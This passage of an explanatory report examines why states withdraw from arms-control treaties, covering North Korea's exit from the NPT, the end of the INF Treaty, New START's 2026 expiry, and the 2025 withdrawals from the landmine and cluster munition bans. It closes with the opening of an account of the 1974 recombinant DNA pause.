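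The deal collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments rejected this argument, but the parties to the treaty never formally decided whether North Korea had left.

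By the end of February 2003, North Korea had restarted its reactor without inspectors. It later extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. In the meantime, the IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council, which adopted no resolution until 2006, and China hosted talks that did not stop the programme.

### Did the notice periods give time to respond?

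| | Japan | United States | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 2 years | 6 months | 3 months in 1993; 1 day in 2003 |
| Exit | 31 December 1936 | 13 June 2002 | 11 January 2003 (disputed) |
| First formerly forbidden act | Laid down the *Yamato*, November 1937 | Used a ship's radar in a test against a long-range missile, October 2002 | Ran a reactor without inspectors, February 2003; tested a bomb, October 2006 |
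| Time from exit to act | 10 months | 4 months | Under 2 months; 3 years and 9 months |
| What other parties did between notice and act | Signed a replacement treaty; Britain began two battleships | Russia signed the Moscow Treaty and renounced START II | Suspension and a deal after the 1993 notice; referral to the Security Council in 2003 |

The notice periods gave the other parties some warning, but most of it came from the time the weapons took to build. Japan finished the *Yamato* four years after laying it down. The United States installed its first interceptors in Alaska in 2004, two years after it became free to do so. If a treaty covered something a state could build in a few weeks, nearly all of the warning would have to come from the notice period.

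Adding the notice period to the breakout time can also overstate how much warning other states get, because states prepare before they leave. Japanese designers were working on the *Yamato* by the time Japan gave notice, and American workers were clearing ground in Alaska in 2001. North Korea already had the reactor and the fuel rods when it left, and it had already broken the treaty's inspection rules, so its exit date is a poor guide to when it stopped complying.

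The notice period changed the outcome only in 1993, when North Korea wanted things the United States could give and the deadline forced the two governments to talk. In 2001, Russia had little to offer that Bush wanted more than the freedom to build missile defences. Britain and the United States could have kept Japan in the naval treaty only by granting it equality, which they were unwilling to do.

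The 1993 success also left a loophole, because North Korea had suspended its notice instead of cancelling it. Almost ten years later, it could claim that only one day of the notice period remained. Drafters could close this loophole by requiring a state that halts its withdrawal to restart the notice period if it later decides to leave.

### What had changed since the states signed

The circumstances of all three states had changed since they joined. In 1922, Japan's government could not afford a naval race with the United States and accepted the smaller fleet. By 1934, Japan had seized Manchuria and announced its departure from the League of Nations, and opponents of the treaty dominated its navy. The United States had signed the ABM Treaty with a rival superpower, the Soviet Union, which had since dissolved. North Korea had joined the NPT under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had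 promised it reactors. By 1993, it had lost Soviet protection and the promised reactors.

This pattern is easy to find, because any state's position changes over ten or thirty years. The direction of the change seems to matter more than its size. Russia's position had changed even more than America's by 2001, but Russia wanted to keep the ABM Treaty. It had grown weaker and could not afford a race in missile defences, so the limits suited it better than before. Japan and the United States left when they had come to see the limits as holding them back.

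North Korea fits this pattern less well. It was growing weaker, like the states that tend to leave international organisations in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data. Its aims may not have changed either, since it had apparently been separating plutonium in secret before it let inspectors in.

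## The INF Treaty's collapse and the expiry of New START

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia had broken it. Russia never withdrew, unlike North Korea, which apparently broke the Non-Proliferation Treaty before leaving it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Neither treaty has a successor.

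### What the INF Treaty banned

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

The bargain began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with up to three warheads that could reach almost all of NATO's European members. NATO responded by basing American missiles in Europe. *The INF Treaty* (Anderson and Nelson, 2019) explains that European governments had asked for these missiles as proof that the United States would defend them, while American commanders were generally satisfied with the nuclear forces they already had. Soviet leaders feared that the new missiles could destroy their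 command centres in a surprise attack. The treaty therefore removed a serious threat to the Soviet Union, and the United States gave up weapons it had little military use for.

The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but the right to inspect lasted only thirteen years, until May 2001. The negotiators assumed that by then the missiles would be long gone and the two sides would trust each other. After inspections ended, each government relied on satellites and other intelligence. A joint body, the Special Verification Commission, met only when either government asked.

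### The 9M729

Russia wanted to end the treaty years before the United States did. Its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, raised the possibility of leaving with American officials in 2005. In 2007 Putin complained that North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel all had missiles of the kind the treaty banned, while only Russia and the United States were barred from having them. Most of these countries are much closer to Russia than to the United States. Russia asked whether the two governments could end the treaty together. The United States declined. It did join Russia in inviting other countries to accept the ban, but China and the others were not interested.

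Russia could then have left lawfully on six months' notice. Instead, Anderson and Nelson write, it decided to violate the treaty secretly with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729 (SSC-8 to NATO). American intelligence officials later said Russia hid the violation by testing the missile in two ways. It first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then from a mobile launcher over shorter distances, so neither kind of test looked like a breach by itself.

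Russia gained by violating the INF Treaty secretly instead of withdrawing, because the treaty still restrained the United States as long as the violation stayed hidden. If Russia had withdrawn, the United States could have based new missiles in Europe at once.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | The United States begins to worry about Russian missile development |
| 2008 | Flight tests of the 9M729 begin, according to later US intelligence |
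| Spring 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| January 2014 | It informs its NATO allies |
| July 2014 | It publicly accuses Russia |
| November 2016 | The Special Verification Commission first meets on the dispute |
| Early 2017 | American officials say Russia has deployed the missile |
| October 2018 | President Trump says the United States will leave |
| 1 February 2019 | The United States announces its withdrawal; Russia suspends the treaty the next day |
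| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

The United States first confronted Russia five years after the first flight test, and took another six years to leave the treaty. In the repeated-game model, a slow response does as much harm as slow detection. Anderson and Nelson criticise the United States for leaving the Commission unused for so long. They suspect that Russia took the quiet diplomacy as a sign that the Americans would not impose serious consequences.

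Russia denied violating the treaty. At first it said it did not know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States publicly named the 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was less than 500 km. Its most substantial counter-charge was that launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles, since the US Navy fires them from the same type of launcher, the Mark 41. Anderson and Nelson call the Russian allegations spurious and say Russia made them only after the United States had confronted it.

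In late 2017 the Trump administration added economic and military pressure to the talks, including research, which the treaty permitted, on a missile of its own. Russia eventually offered to let the Americans inspect the 9M729 and watch a test. According to a 2019 analysis by the Carnegie Moscow Center, the Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. The analysis adds that the treaty had no detailed method for determining a cruise missile's range. Without one, the offer was less generous than it sounds, because a test in which the missile flew 480 km would not prove that it could not fly 2,000 km.

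### Russian cheating or Chinese missiles

The United States formally justified its withdrawal by citing Russia's violation. When Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal, he said the United States would stay if Russia destroyed the missiles that violated the treaty within six months. By then Russia had deployed several battalions of them. NATO allies publicly supported the decision, although Germany had asked for more time for diplomacy.

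But Trump had also complained in October 2018 that the treaty did not include China. Most of China's land-based missiles had ranges the treaty banned, and they threatened American bases and ships in the western Pacific. John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser when the United States left, had argued in 2014 that the treaty constrained the United States in East Asia but not China.

Russia's violation alone might not have ended the treaty. The United States had known about the 9M729 for years without leaving, and in the 1980s it stayed in the ABM Treaty despite the illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. China's missiles alone might not have been enough either, because the United States had turned down Russia's suggestion of a joint exit when China was already building them. Together, the violation and China's missiles left the treaty with few defenders in Washington. The violation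 gave the United States a legal reason to leave that its allies could accept, and China's buildup gave it a use for the missiles the treaty banned. The United States later deployed its new launchers to Asia first, which supports this explanation.

Anderson and Nelson also blame the treaty's design, which included no regular review conference and no procedure for taking account of new technology or newly armed countries. The treaty was written for two superpowers in Europe, so it stayed the same while missiles spread across Asia.

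They are right about the design, but a review conference would only have given the parties an occasion to talk. Russia and the United States discussed the spread of missiles in 2007 and could not solve the problem, because the countries that had the missiles wanted to keep them. A longer inspection period might not have caught the 9M729 either. Inspectors had been allowed to visit former missile bases and monitor a missile factory at Votkinsk, but the company that developed the 9M729 is in Yekaterinburg.

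A looser ban might have had a better chance of lasting. During the negotiations, the two sides considered applying the limits only west of the Ural Mountains, but the United States rejected this under pressure from Japan, which would have been within range of missiles moved east. Under such a treaty, Russia could have lawfully deployed missiles to counter those of its Asian neighbours, and the United States could have done the same to counter China's.

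### The missiles come back

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an island off California. The missile flew more than 500 km from a Mark 41 launcher, the type Russia had complained about, although the Pentagon said the site in Romania lacked the equipment to launch such a missile.

The test, about two weeks after the United States left the INF Treaty, was mostly a signal. American forces first took a formerly banned weapon abroad in April 2024, nearly five years after the exit, when the army brought a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there. Typhon can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets about 1,600 km away. That July, the United States and Germany announced that temporary deployments of similar weapons to Germany would begin in 2026.

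In 2019 Russia promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the United States did. NATO governments gave the promise little weight because they believed Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. A pledge not to deploy first is hard to build on when the two sides disagree about whether one of them already has. In 2020 Putin offered to keep the 9M729 out of European Russia and proposed mutual inspections, but NATO turned this down too.

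In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its moratorium, citing the American launchers in the Philippines and elsewhere. In December Belarus said it was hosting the Oreshnik.

Ukrainian officials said in October 2025 that Russia had fired the 9M729 at their country 23 times since August, and that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If so, the missile can fly more than twice as far as Russia claimed, though Russia may have improved it after the treaty ended.

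### New START's fifteen years

New START was the eighth agreement since 1972 to limit the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, according to Knox's *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026). It entered into force on 5 February 2011. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers in all, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Each side could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year.

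New START had a ten-year term, which the parties could extend once, by up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration offered a short extension in return for a freeze on all warheads and new verification measures, and Russia refused. President Biden took office in January 2021, and he and Putin extended the treaty for the full five years two days before it was due to expire.

Verification under New START broke down long before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. He made a return conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine, and on France and Britain joining future talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia stopped sharing data on its forces, and the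 United States did the same in response. A Russian diplomat said that notices of missile tests would stop too (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Russia soon clarified that it would still announce long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

Russia said it would keep to the limits, and it mostly did. In its last declaration, for September 2022, it reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the maximum of 1,550. American officials later judged that it had not gone far over the limit, though it may have exceeded it by a small number during parts of 2024. A few extra warheads would have had no military value. Suspending the treaty let Russia punish the United States for supporting Ukraine without starting an arms race it might lose.

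### Expiry without an answer

By 2025 the parties had already used New START's one extension, so a binding limit would have required a new agreement and, probably, approval by two-thirds of the US Senate. On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) cites press reports, confirmed only by the Russian side, that American and Russian officials discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi just before the deadline. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

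Trump said the same day that he wanted a new and better treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023, so the United States would only have been binding itself. He also said that the United States might soon face two nuclear equals, Russia and China. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision on these grounds. Rubio's complaint about Russian conduct is fair on inspections and data, but weaker on the treaty's numerical limits, which the American government itself thought Russia had largely respected.

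New START's limits unravelled rather than being lifted, because Russia wanted to keep them and the United States let them expire. The treaty had a fixed term, so the United States could let the limits lapse by not answering Russia's letter, without giving notice or a reason.

Comparing New START with the INF Treaty partly supports Koremenos's case for end dates. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, but both sides probably complied for only about twenty of them. Both sides seem to have kept to New START's central limits for nearly all of its fifteen years. But New START's deadline did not produce a better treaty. The parties extended the old terms unchanged in 2021, and the treaty expired in 2026 with no agreement to follow it.

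The expiry of an earlier treaty, START I, had gone differently. It lapsed in December 2009, fourteen months before its successor, New START, entered into force. The gap did little harm because negotiations were well advanced and both presidents had said they would continue in the spirit of the old treaty. An end date helps parties who already want a new agreement.

### The first ten months without limits

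Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States made no such promise, and a senior official, Thomas DiNanno, pointed out that it had warheads in reserve. Both countries could add, or "upload", stored warheads to missiles and bombers they already have. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many they could add.

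| | United States | Russia | Time the United States would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400 more warheads | About 400 more | Up to several years |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 more | 200 to 300 more | Many months |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

If the United States and Russia both expanded their deployed nuclear arsenals as much as possible, those arsenals could nearly double. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives a lower maximum increase for Russia, 60%, and estimates that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days.

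Neither government has announced an increase. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said the Americans were not yet talking openly about adding warheads but had confirmed that they were ready to use their reserve and to convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti (2026). Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START. At the end of October, Balzer (2026) still argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration would be right to add warheads, which suggests that the administration had not visibly begun to do so.

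Small increases in deployed warheads could already have happened without outsiders knowing. Satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads each missile carries, and the official declarations have stopped.

The Carnegie Moscow Center's analysis had predicted that neither side would rush to expand its forces at first. It argued that each would expect the other to match any build-up, and that neither would want a much larger force just because it was allowed one. Both were already paying for expensive modernisation. The analysis also warned that this restraint would not last, because without reliable information each side might come to overestimate the other.

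In August the Pentagon previewed new guidance that puts more weight on limited nuclear strikes with shorter-range weapons. It would reportedly put less weight on destroying an enemy's long-range missiles before they can be used. Because destroying those missiles is a main argument for having more warheads, the change could weaken the case for a larger long-range force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). The guidance alarmed members of Congress who want a bigger arsenal.

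In August Kommersant cited a source who said that the United States and Russia were holding no dialogue on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September Putin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said the joint statement would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The statement contained no steps towards limits. Still, the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that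 the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up, and that he would find this hard to do.

### Did one treaty's end cause the next?

The ABM Treaty ended in 2002, the INF Treaty in 2019 and New START in 2026. Between the last two, the United States and Russia also left the Open Skies Treaty. Each of these endings may have led to the next, or they may all have had the same causes, such as worsening relations, and could have come in any order.

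If one exit causes another, the first should have changed something that mattered to the second decision. The clearest example is the Open Skies Treaty, which became a worse deal for Russia when the United States left in November 2020. Russia could no longer fly over the United States to photograph its forces, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might pass their photographs to the Americans. Russia asked the allies to guarantee that they would not, did not get what it wanted, and left in December 2021.

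The link between the ABM and INF treaties is plausible but looser. According to Anderson and Nelson, Putin has been convinced since the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty that the United States wanted to undermine Russia's nuclear deterrent, and only three years after that withdrawal Russia was talking about leaving the INF Treaty. But the reason Russia gave was its neighbours' missiles, which the ABM Treaty had not limited. That reason is more believable because Russia gave it years before it had a publicly known violation to excuse. The ABM withdrawal probably made Russian leaders more willing to abandon other limits, but it probably wasn't the main cause of the INF Treaty's collapse.

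Little evidence suggests that the INF Treaty's collapse caused New START to end. Biden and Putin extended New START eighteen months after the INF Treaty ended. Russia later suspended it over the war in Ukraine, and the United States let it expire largely because of China. Both could have happened even if the INF Treaty had still been in force.

The 1980s are also evidence against a chain reaction. Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in 1983. In 1986 President Reagan abandoned the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range weapons that both sides had mostly observed. He also accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty. Yet the ABM Treaty survived, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987 and START I in 1991. The new factor was Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and was willing to make concessions to get them.

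Bad relations between the United States and Russia are only part of the explanation. Relations were fairly good when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. China's growing forces also gave the United States a reason to drop both the INF Treaty and New START, and would have done so even if it had been on excellent terms with Russia.

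One treaty's collapse seems to make it harder to replace another. The Carnegie Moscow Center expected in 2019 that alleged Russian violations would come up in any debate about a new treaty, and in 2026 Rubio used Russia's record to justify letting New START expire. This affects agreements already in force less, because a government has to act to end them, whereas a new treaty needs support from sceptical senators.

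Russian records might show when the government decided to build the 9M729, and whether its planners were thinking about American missile defences or about China. American records might show whether anyone expected to keep the INF Treaty if Russia had destroyed its missiles. Until historians can read them, the best available test of why states leave treaties is to compare agreements that an earlier exit had made less valuable with agreements it had not affected, during the same years of hostility. Open Skies had lost value in this way, and it did not survive. Russia kept the 1988 agreement on announcing missile launches, which had kept its value, even as it suspended New START. Two cases are very few, but they fit the idea that states leave when a treaty stops benefiting them, and that hostility alone is not always enough to make them leave.

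## Withdrawals from the landmine and cluster munition bans

The INF Treaty lost support partly because China and others stayed free to build the missiles it banned. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines has a similar gap because Russia never joined. No member had left before 2025, when five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving and Ukraine declared the treaty suspended.

### What the two treaties ban

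By the mid-1990s, UN talks on landmines had achieved little, because they needed every state to agree and the states that used mines most would not. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months and sign a complete ban, whether or not the major powers joined. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) records that 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. It entered into force in March 1999.

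Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten. The treaty allows no reservations and doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines. Membership reached 166 in 2025. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

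The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions contains almost the same promise about weapons that open in the air and scatter many small bombs. Some of the small bombs fail to explode and then act like landmines. The online encyclopedia entry *Convention on Cluster Munitions* lists 112 parties. The same major powers have not joined, and neither has Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

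Campaigners wanted both treaties to create a stigma, so that even governments outside them would be ashamed to use the weapons.

### Leaving before a war starts

The two treaties have the same exit terms. Article 20 of the cluster munitions treaty, in the conference's *Presidency Text transmitted to the Plenary* (2008), lets any member withdraw by notifying the other members, the UN and the Security Council. The member must give a "full explanation" of its reasons, but unlike the supreme-interests clause, the article sets no test for those reasons. The withdrawal takes effect after six months. If the state is in an armed conflict at that point, the withdrawal takes effect only when the conflict ends.

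The rule on armed conflict keeps a government from leaving the ban when it most wants the weapon, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave early. A government that waits until it is attacked, or is attacked during the notice period, is bound for the rest of the war. By 2025, Ukraine's neighbours could see that it had been in that position for years.

### Six exits from two treaties

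Lithuania left the cluster munitions ban first. It gave notice in September 2024, citing worsening regional security, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that treaty. All five countries then left the mine ban.

| State | Joined the mine ban | Gave notice | Left | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | An "existential threat" from Russia; needs flexibility |
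| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Other weapons cannot replace what mines add |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Mines would slow an invasion and deter one |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Must be ready for long, large-scale war |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Enemies could exploit its restraint |

In 2025 the United Nations published notices of withdrawal from the landmine ban by Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland. Finland explained its decision in three sentences. Poland had told the other members in June that "Effective disarmament cannot be one-sided". Lithuania gave the fullest explanation, arguing that joining the ban does not protect a state from mines, since Russia had laid them all over Ukraine, which was a member.

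People disagree about whether anti-personnel mines would help much against Russia. The director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines said they would do nothing. Ukrainians point out that Russian minefields stalled Ukraine's offensive. Those minefields also contained anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so the offensive doesn't show how much the banned mines add. Lithuania and Estonia claimed only that anti-personnel mines would be useful in combination with other weapons.

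Only five countries have left the mine ban. The treaty had 166 members before the exits, and Lebanon joined in May 2026, which would leave 162. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, gave the same total in November.

New production is harder to track. In early 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reported that Finland, Lithuania and Poland all planned to make mines. *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, said only that the exit would allow Finland to start planning to reintroduce them. In December 2026, Global Rift described NATO's eastern members as planning to lay mines again. On cluster munitions, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) noted new threats of procurement and proliferation that summer.

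### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine joined the mine ban in 2005 but was slow to carry it out. In 2020, long after its deadline for destroying its stockpile, it still held about 3.4 million mines, though it had destroyed more than two million since 2015 while fighting Russian-backed forces. In 2016 and 2018 it asked the other members what a state should do when a non-member attacks it. Nobody answered, according to *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), by Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, two lawyers at Ukraine's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity.

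Ukraine could not withdraw during the war, so on 15 July 2025 its parliament voted to suspend the treaty instead, with 299 of the 334 members present in favour and none against. Ukraine notified the UN three days later. The law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers fundamental changes of circumstance. The foreign ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given it an advantage that nobody could have foreseen when Ukraine joined, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

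Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, examines the possible legal grounds for suspension in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). The treaty has no clause on suspension. One could argue that a state with the right to leave may also take the smaller step of suspending, but then the conditions for leaving would also apply, so the suspension would have to wait until the war ends. Ukraine can't cite Russia's conduct as a breach of the treaty, because Russia isn't a party.

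The remaining argument for suspension is that circumstances have changed. According to Kolb, no international tribunal has accepted this argument since the Vienna Convention entered into force. It is especially hard to make here because the treaty's drafters had war in mind and banned the mines "under any circumstances". Zavorotko and Plotnikov reply that Ukraine faces more than an ordinary war. They cite the failure of the security assurances it received in 1994 and what Ukraine describes as a Russian intention to exterminate it as a nation. Kolb doesn't rule the argument out, but even if it is valid, Ukraine would have to consult the other parties first, so it could not suspend the treaty immediately on its own.

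Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the members' annual meeting declared in December 2025 that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Ukraine didn't attend. The meeting has no power to judge violations, and the declaration seems to have changed little on the battlefield. UN News (2025) cited signs that Ukraine had used mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. The United States also announced in late 2024 that it would send Ukraine mines, which members may not accept.

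Ukraine says it will return to full compliance once the threat has passed, a promise its neighbours did not make in their withdrawal notices. But the neighbours left lawfully, while Ukraine probably broke the treaty.

### Threat, coordination or imitation

Six neighbouring states turned against the mine ban within two months. They may have reacted separately to the same threat, agreed to act together, or copied whichever moved first.

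The shared threat explains very well which states withdrew. In early 2025, eight states that border Russia by land belonged to the mine ban, according to the membership list in the United Nations' *Chapter XXVI*. Five of them left and Ukraine suspended its participation, while Norway and Russia's ally Belarus stayed. None of the 158 members without a land border with Russia left.

Norway, one of the eight, is in NATO and borders Russia, yet it stayed in the mine ban and objected to Ukraine's suspension of it. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 km long, compared with more than 1,300 km for Finland, and diplomats adopted the ban in its capital, Oslo. So a threatened state can stay in if the threat is less pressing or its attachment to the treaty is stronger.

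The Russian threat explains the timing of the withdrawals much less well. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, but all five states stayed in the mine ban until 2025. If each had reacted separately, we would expect their decisions to be spread over several years.

Coordination explains the timing better. In March 2025 ministers from the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine ban. Ukrinform's *Lithuania tells UN of pulling from landmine ban treaty* calls this a regional decision. The Baltic states filed their notices on the same day, and Latvia's and Lithuania's opened with the same wording. Lithuania also mentioned extensive consultations with regional partners. By acting together, the governments spread the criticism among themselves. Poland filed its notice eight weeks later, after a separate vote in its parliament.

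Imitation probably played a smaller part. Finland's prime minister made a similar recommendation in April, after the other four, but no country had yet left the mine ban, so Finland couldn't have learned from their experience of leaving. The only exit the governments could observe was Lithuania's from the cluster munitions ban, which had brought it little beyond criticism. The case for imitation is stronger for Ukraine. Its foreign ministry pointed to its neighbours' decisions, and Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that these were arguably "the last straw".

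In data like Schmidt's, most of these withdrawals would count as following an earlier one, so they would look contagious, even though one threat and one joint decision account for most of them.

### How the other members responded

The members held their annual meeting in Geneva in the first week of December 2025, about three weeks before the Baltic exits took effect. Some delegations acknowledged the departing states' fears, while others denied that any military use could justify the harm to civilians. In their final report, the members expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak, according to Abramson. The members imposed no penalty, and none of the five governments cancelled its withdrawal.

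Membership elsewhere held and even grew slightly. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new members in eight years (Austria, 2025), but neither has much use for landmines. Lebanon's decision is better evidence of support for the ban. It had cited its security situation as an obstacle since the early 2000s, but it joined on 1 May 2026 despite the war between Israel and Hezbollah (Human Rights Watch, *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty*, 2026). Israel is outside the ban, so Lebanon too has a hostile neighbour that may use mines.

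Lebanon's experience of mines may explain why it reached the opposite conclusion from Poland. Mines and other leftover explosives killed at least 167 people in Lebanon between 2015 and 2024. The governments of Poland and the Baltic states were thinking mainly about how mines might slow an invading army.

In June 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged the states that had left to rejoin quickly (Arab News' *At least 58 states, territories contaminated by mines*). The treaty lost most of the members that had a pressing military reason to want mines, and their restraint meant the most. The damage is therefore greater than the total of 162 members suggests.

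### How much the stigma restrained

The mine ban changed what many states did. Global Rift, citing the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor, reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. Governments that expected to use mines again would have been reluctant to destroy them, even though mines are cheap to replace.

The stigma also seems to have restrained some states that never joined. Until 2024 the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, transferred none and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. Several other non-members adopted their own moratoria. Legal obligation can't explain this restraint, though the United States also fought few wars in which it needed such mines.

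Russia and Myanmar have used mines extensively regardless. American restraint has weakened too, although no neighbour threatens to invade the United States. A change of government was enough to end the geographic limits on where American forces may use mines, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted on 2 December 2025.

For the five states that left, the stigma influenced their explanations more than their actions. Poland withdrew "with deep regret". Lithuania promised fences, warning signs, records of every mined area and prompt clearance after a war. Such promises may save lives if governments keep them. But the Baltic states had belonged to the treaty for about twenty years, and they gave formal notice little more than three months after a joint recommendation to leave. Latvia and Poland left even though they had destroyed their last stocks, Latvia in 2010 and Poland in 2016.

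Finland and Poland had hesitated to join the landmine ban. Poland signed in 1997 but did not ratify until 2012, the year Finland joined. They were members during a period when both governments thought a land war unlikely, so their membership was a weak test of whether they would give up mines they believed they needed.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to MAG. The withdrawals have not yet caused any of this rise, because the Baltic states remained bound by the mine ban until 27 December 2025, and Finland and Poland all year. Myanmar and Syria had the most victims. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the increase to new use, production and acquisition of mines worldwide. The stigma against mines will still have had some effect on the five states if they keep their mines in storage unless Russia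 attacks, but very little if they lay minefields along their borders in peacetime.

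## Restrictions that were lifted on purpose or built to expire

Five states left the mine ban, which stayed in force for everyone else. Other restrictions have ended or loosened because the parties agreed to this, or because the rules set an end date in advance.

A list of famous bans would probably include whaling, Antarctic mining and landmines, but few restrictions that were deliberately lifted or allowed to expire. Once the parties lift a ban, nobody campaigns to keep it, and people soon forget it. Some endings, such as an embargo expiring on schedule, were also too uneventful to be remembered. An estimate of how often bans become permanent would therefore be too high if it were based on such a list.

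### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1974 scientists could join DNA from different sources, called recombinant DNA, and insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. John Morrow and colleagues, for example, put frog genes into a common gut bacterium. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), some scientists feared that genes for cancer or drug resistance could cross between species and escape from the laboratory, while entrepreneurs saw a business opportunity.

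Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 asking researchers to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, into bacteria. Other genetic research could continue. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

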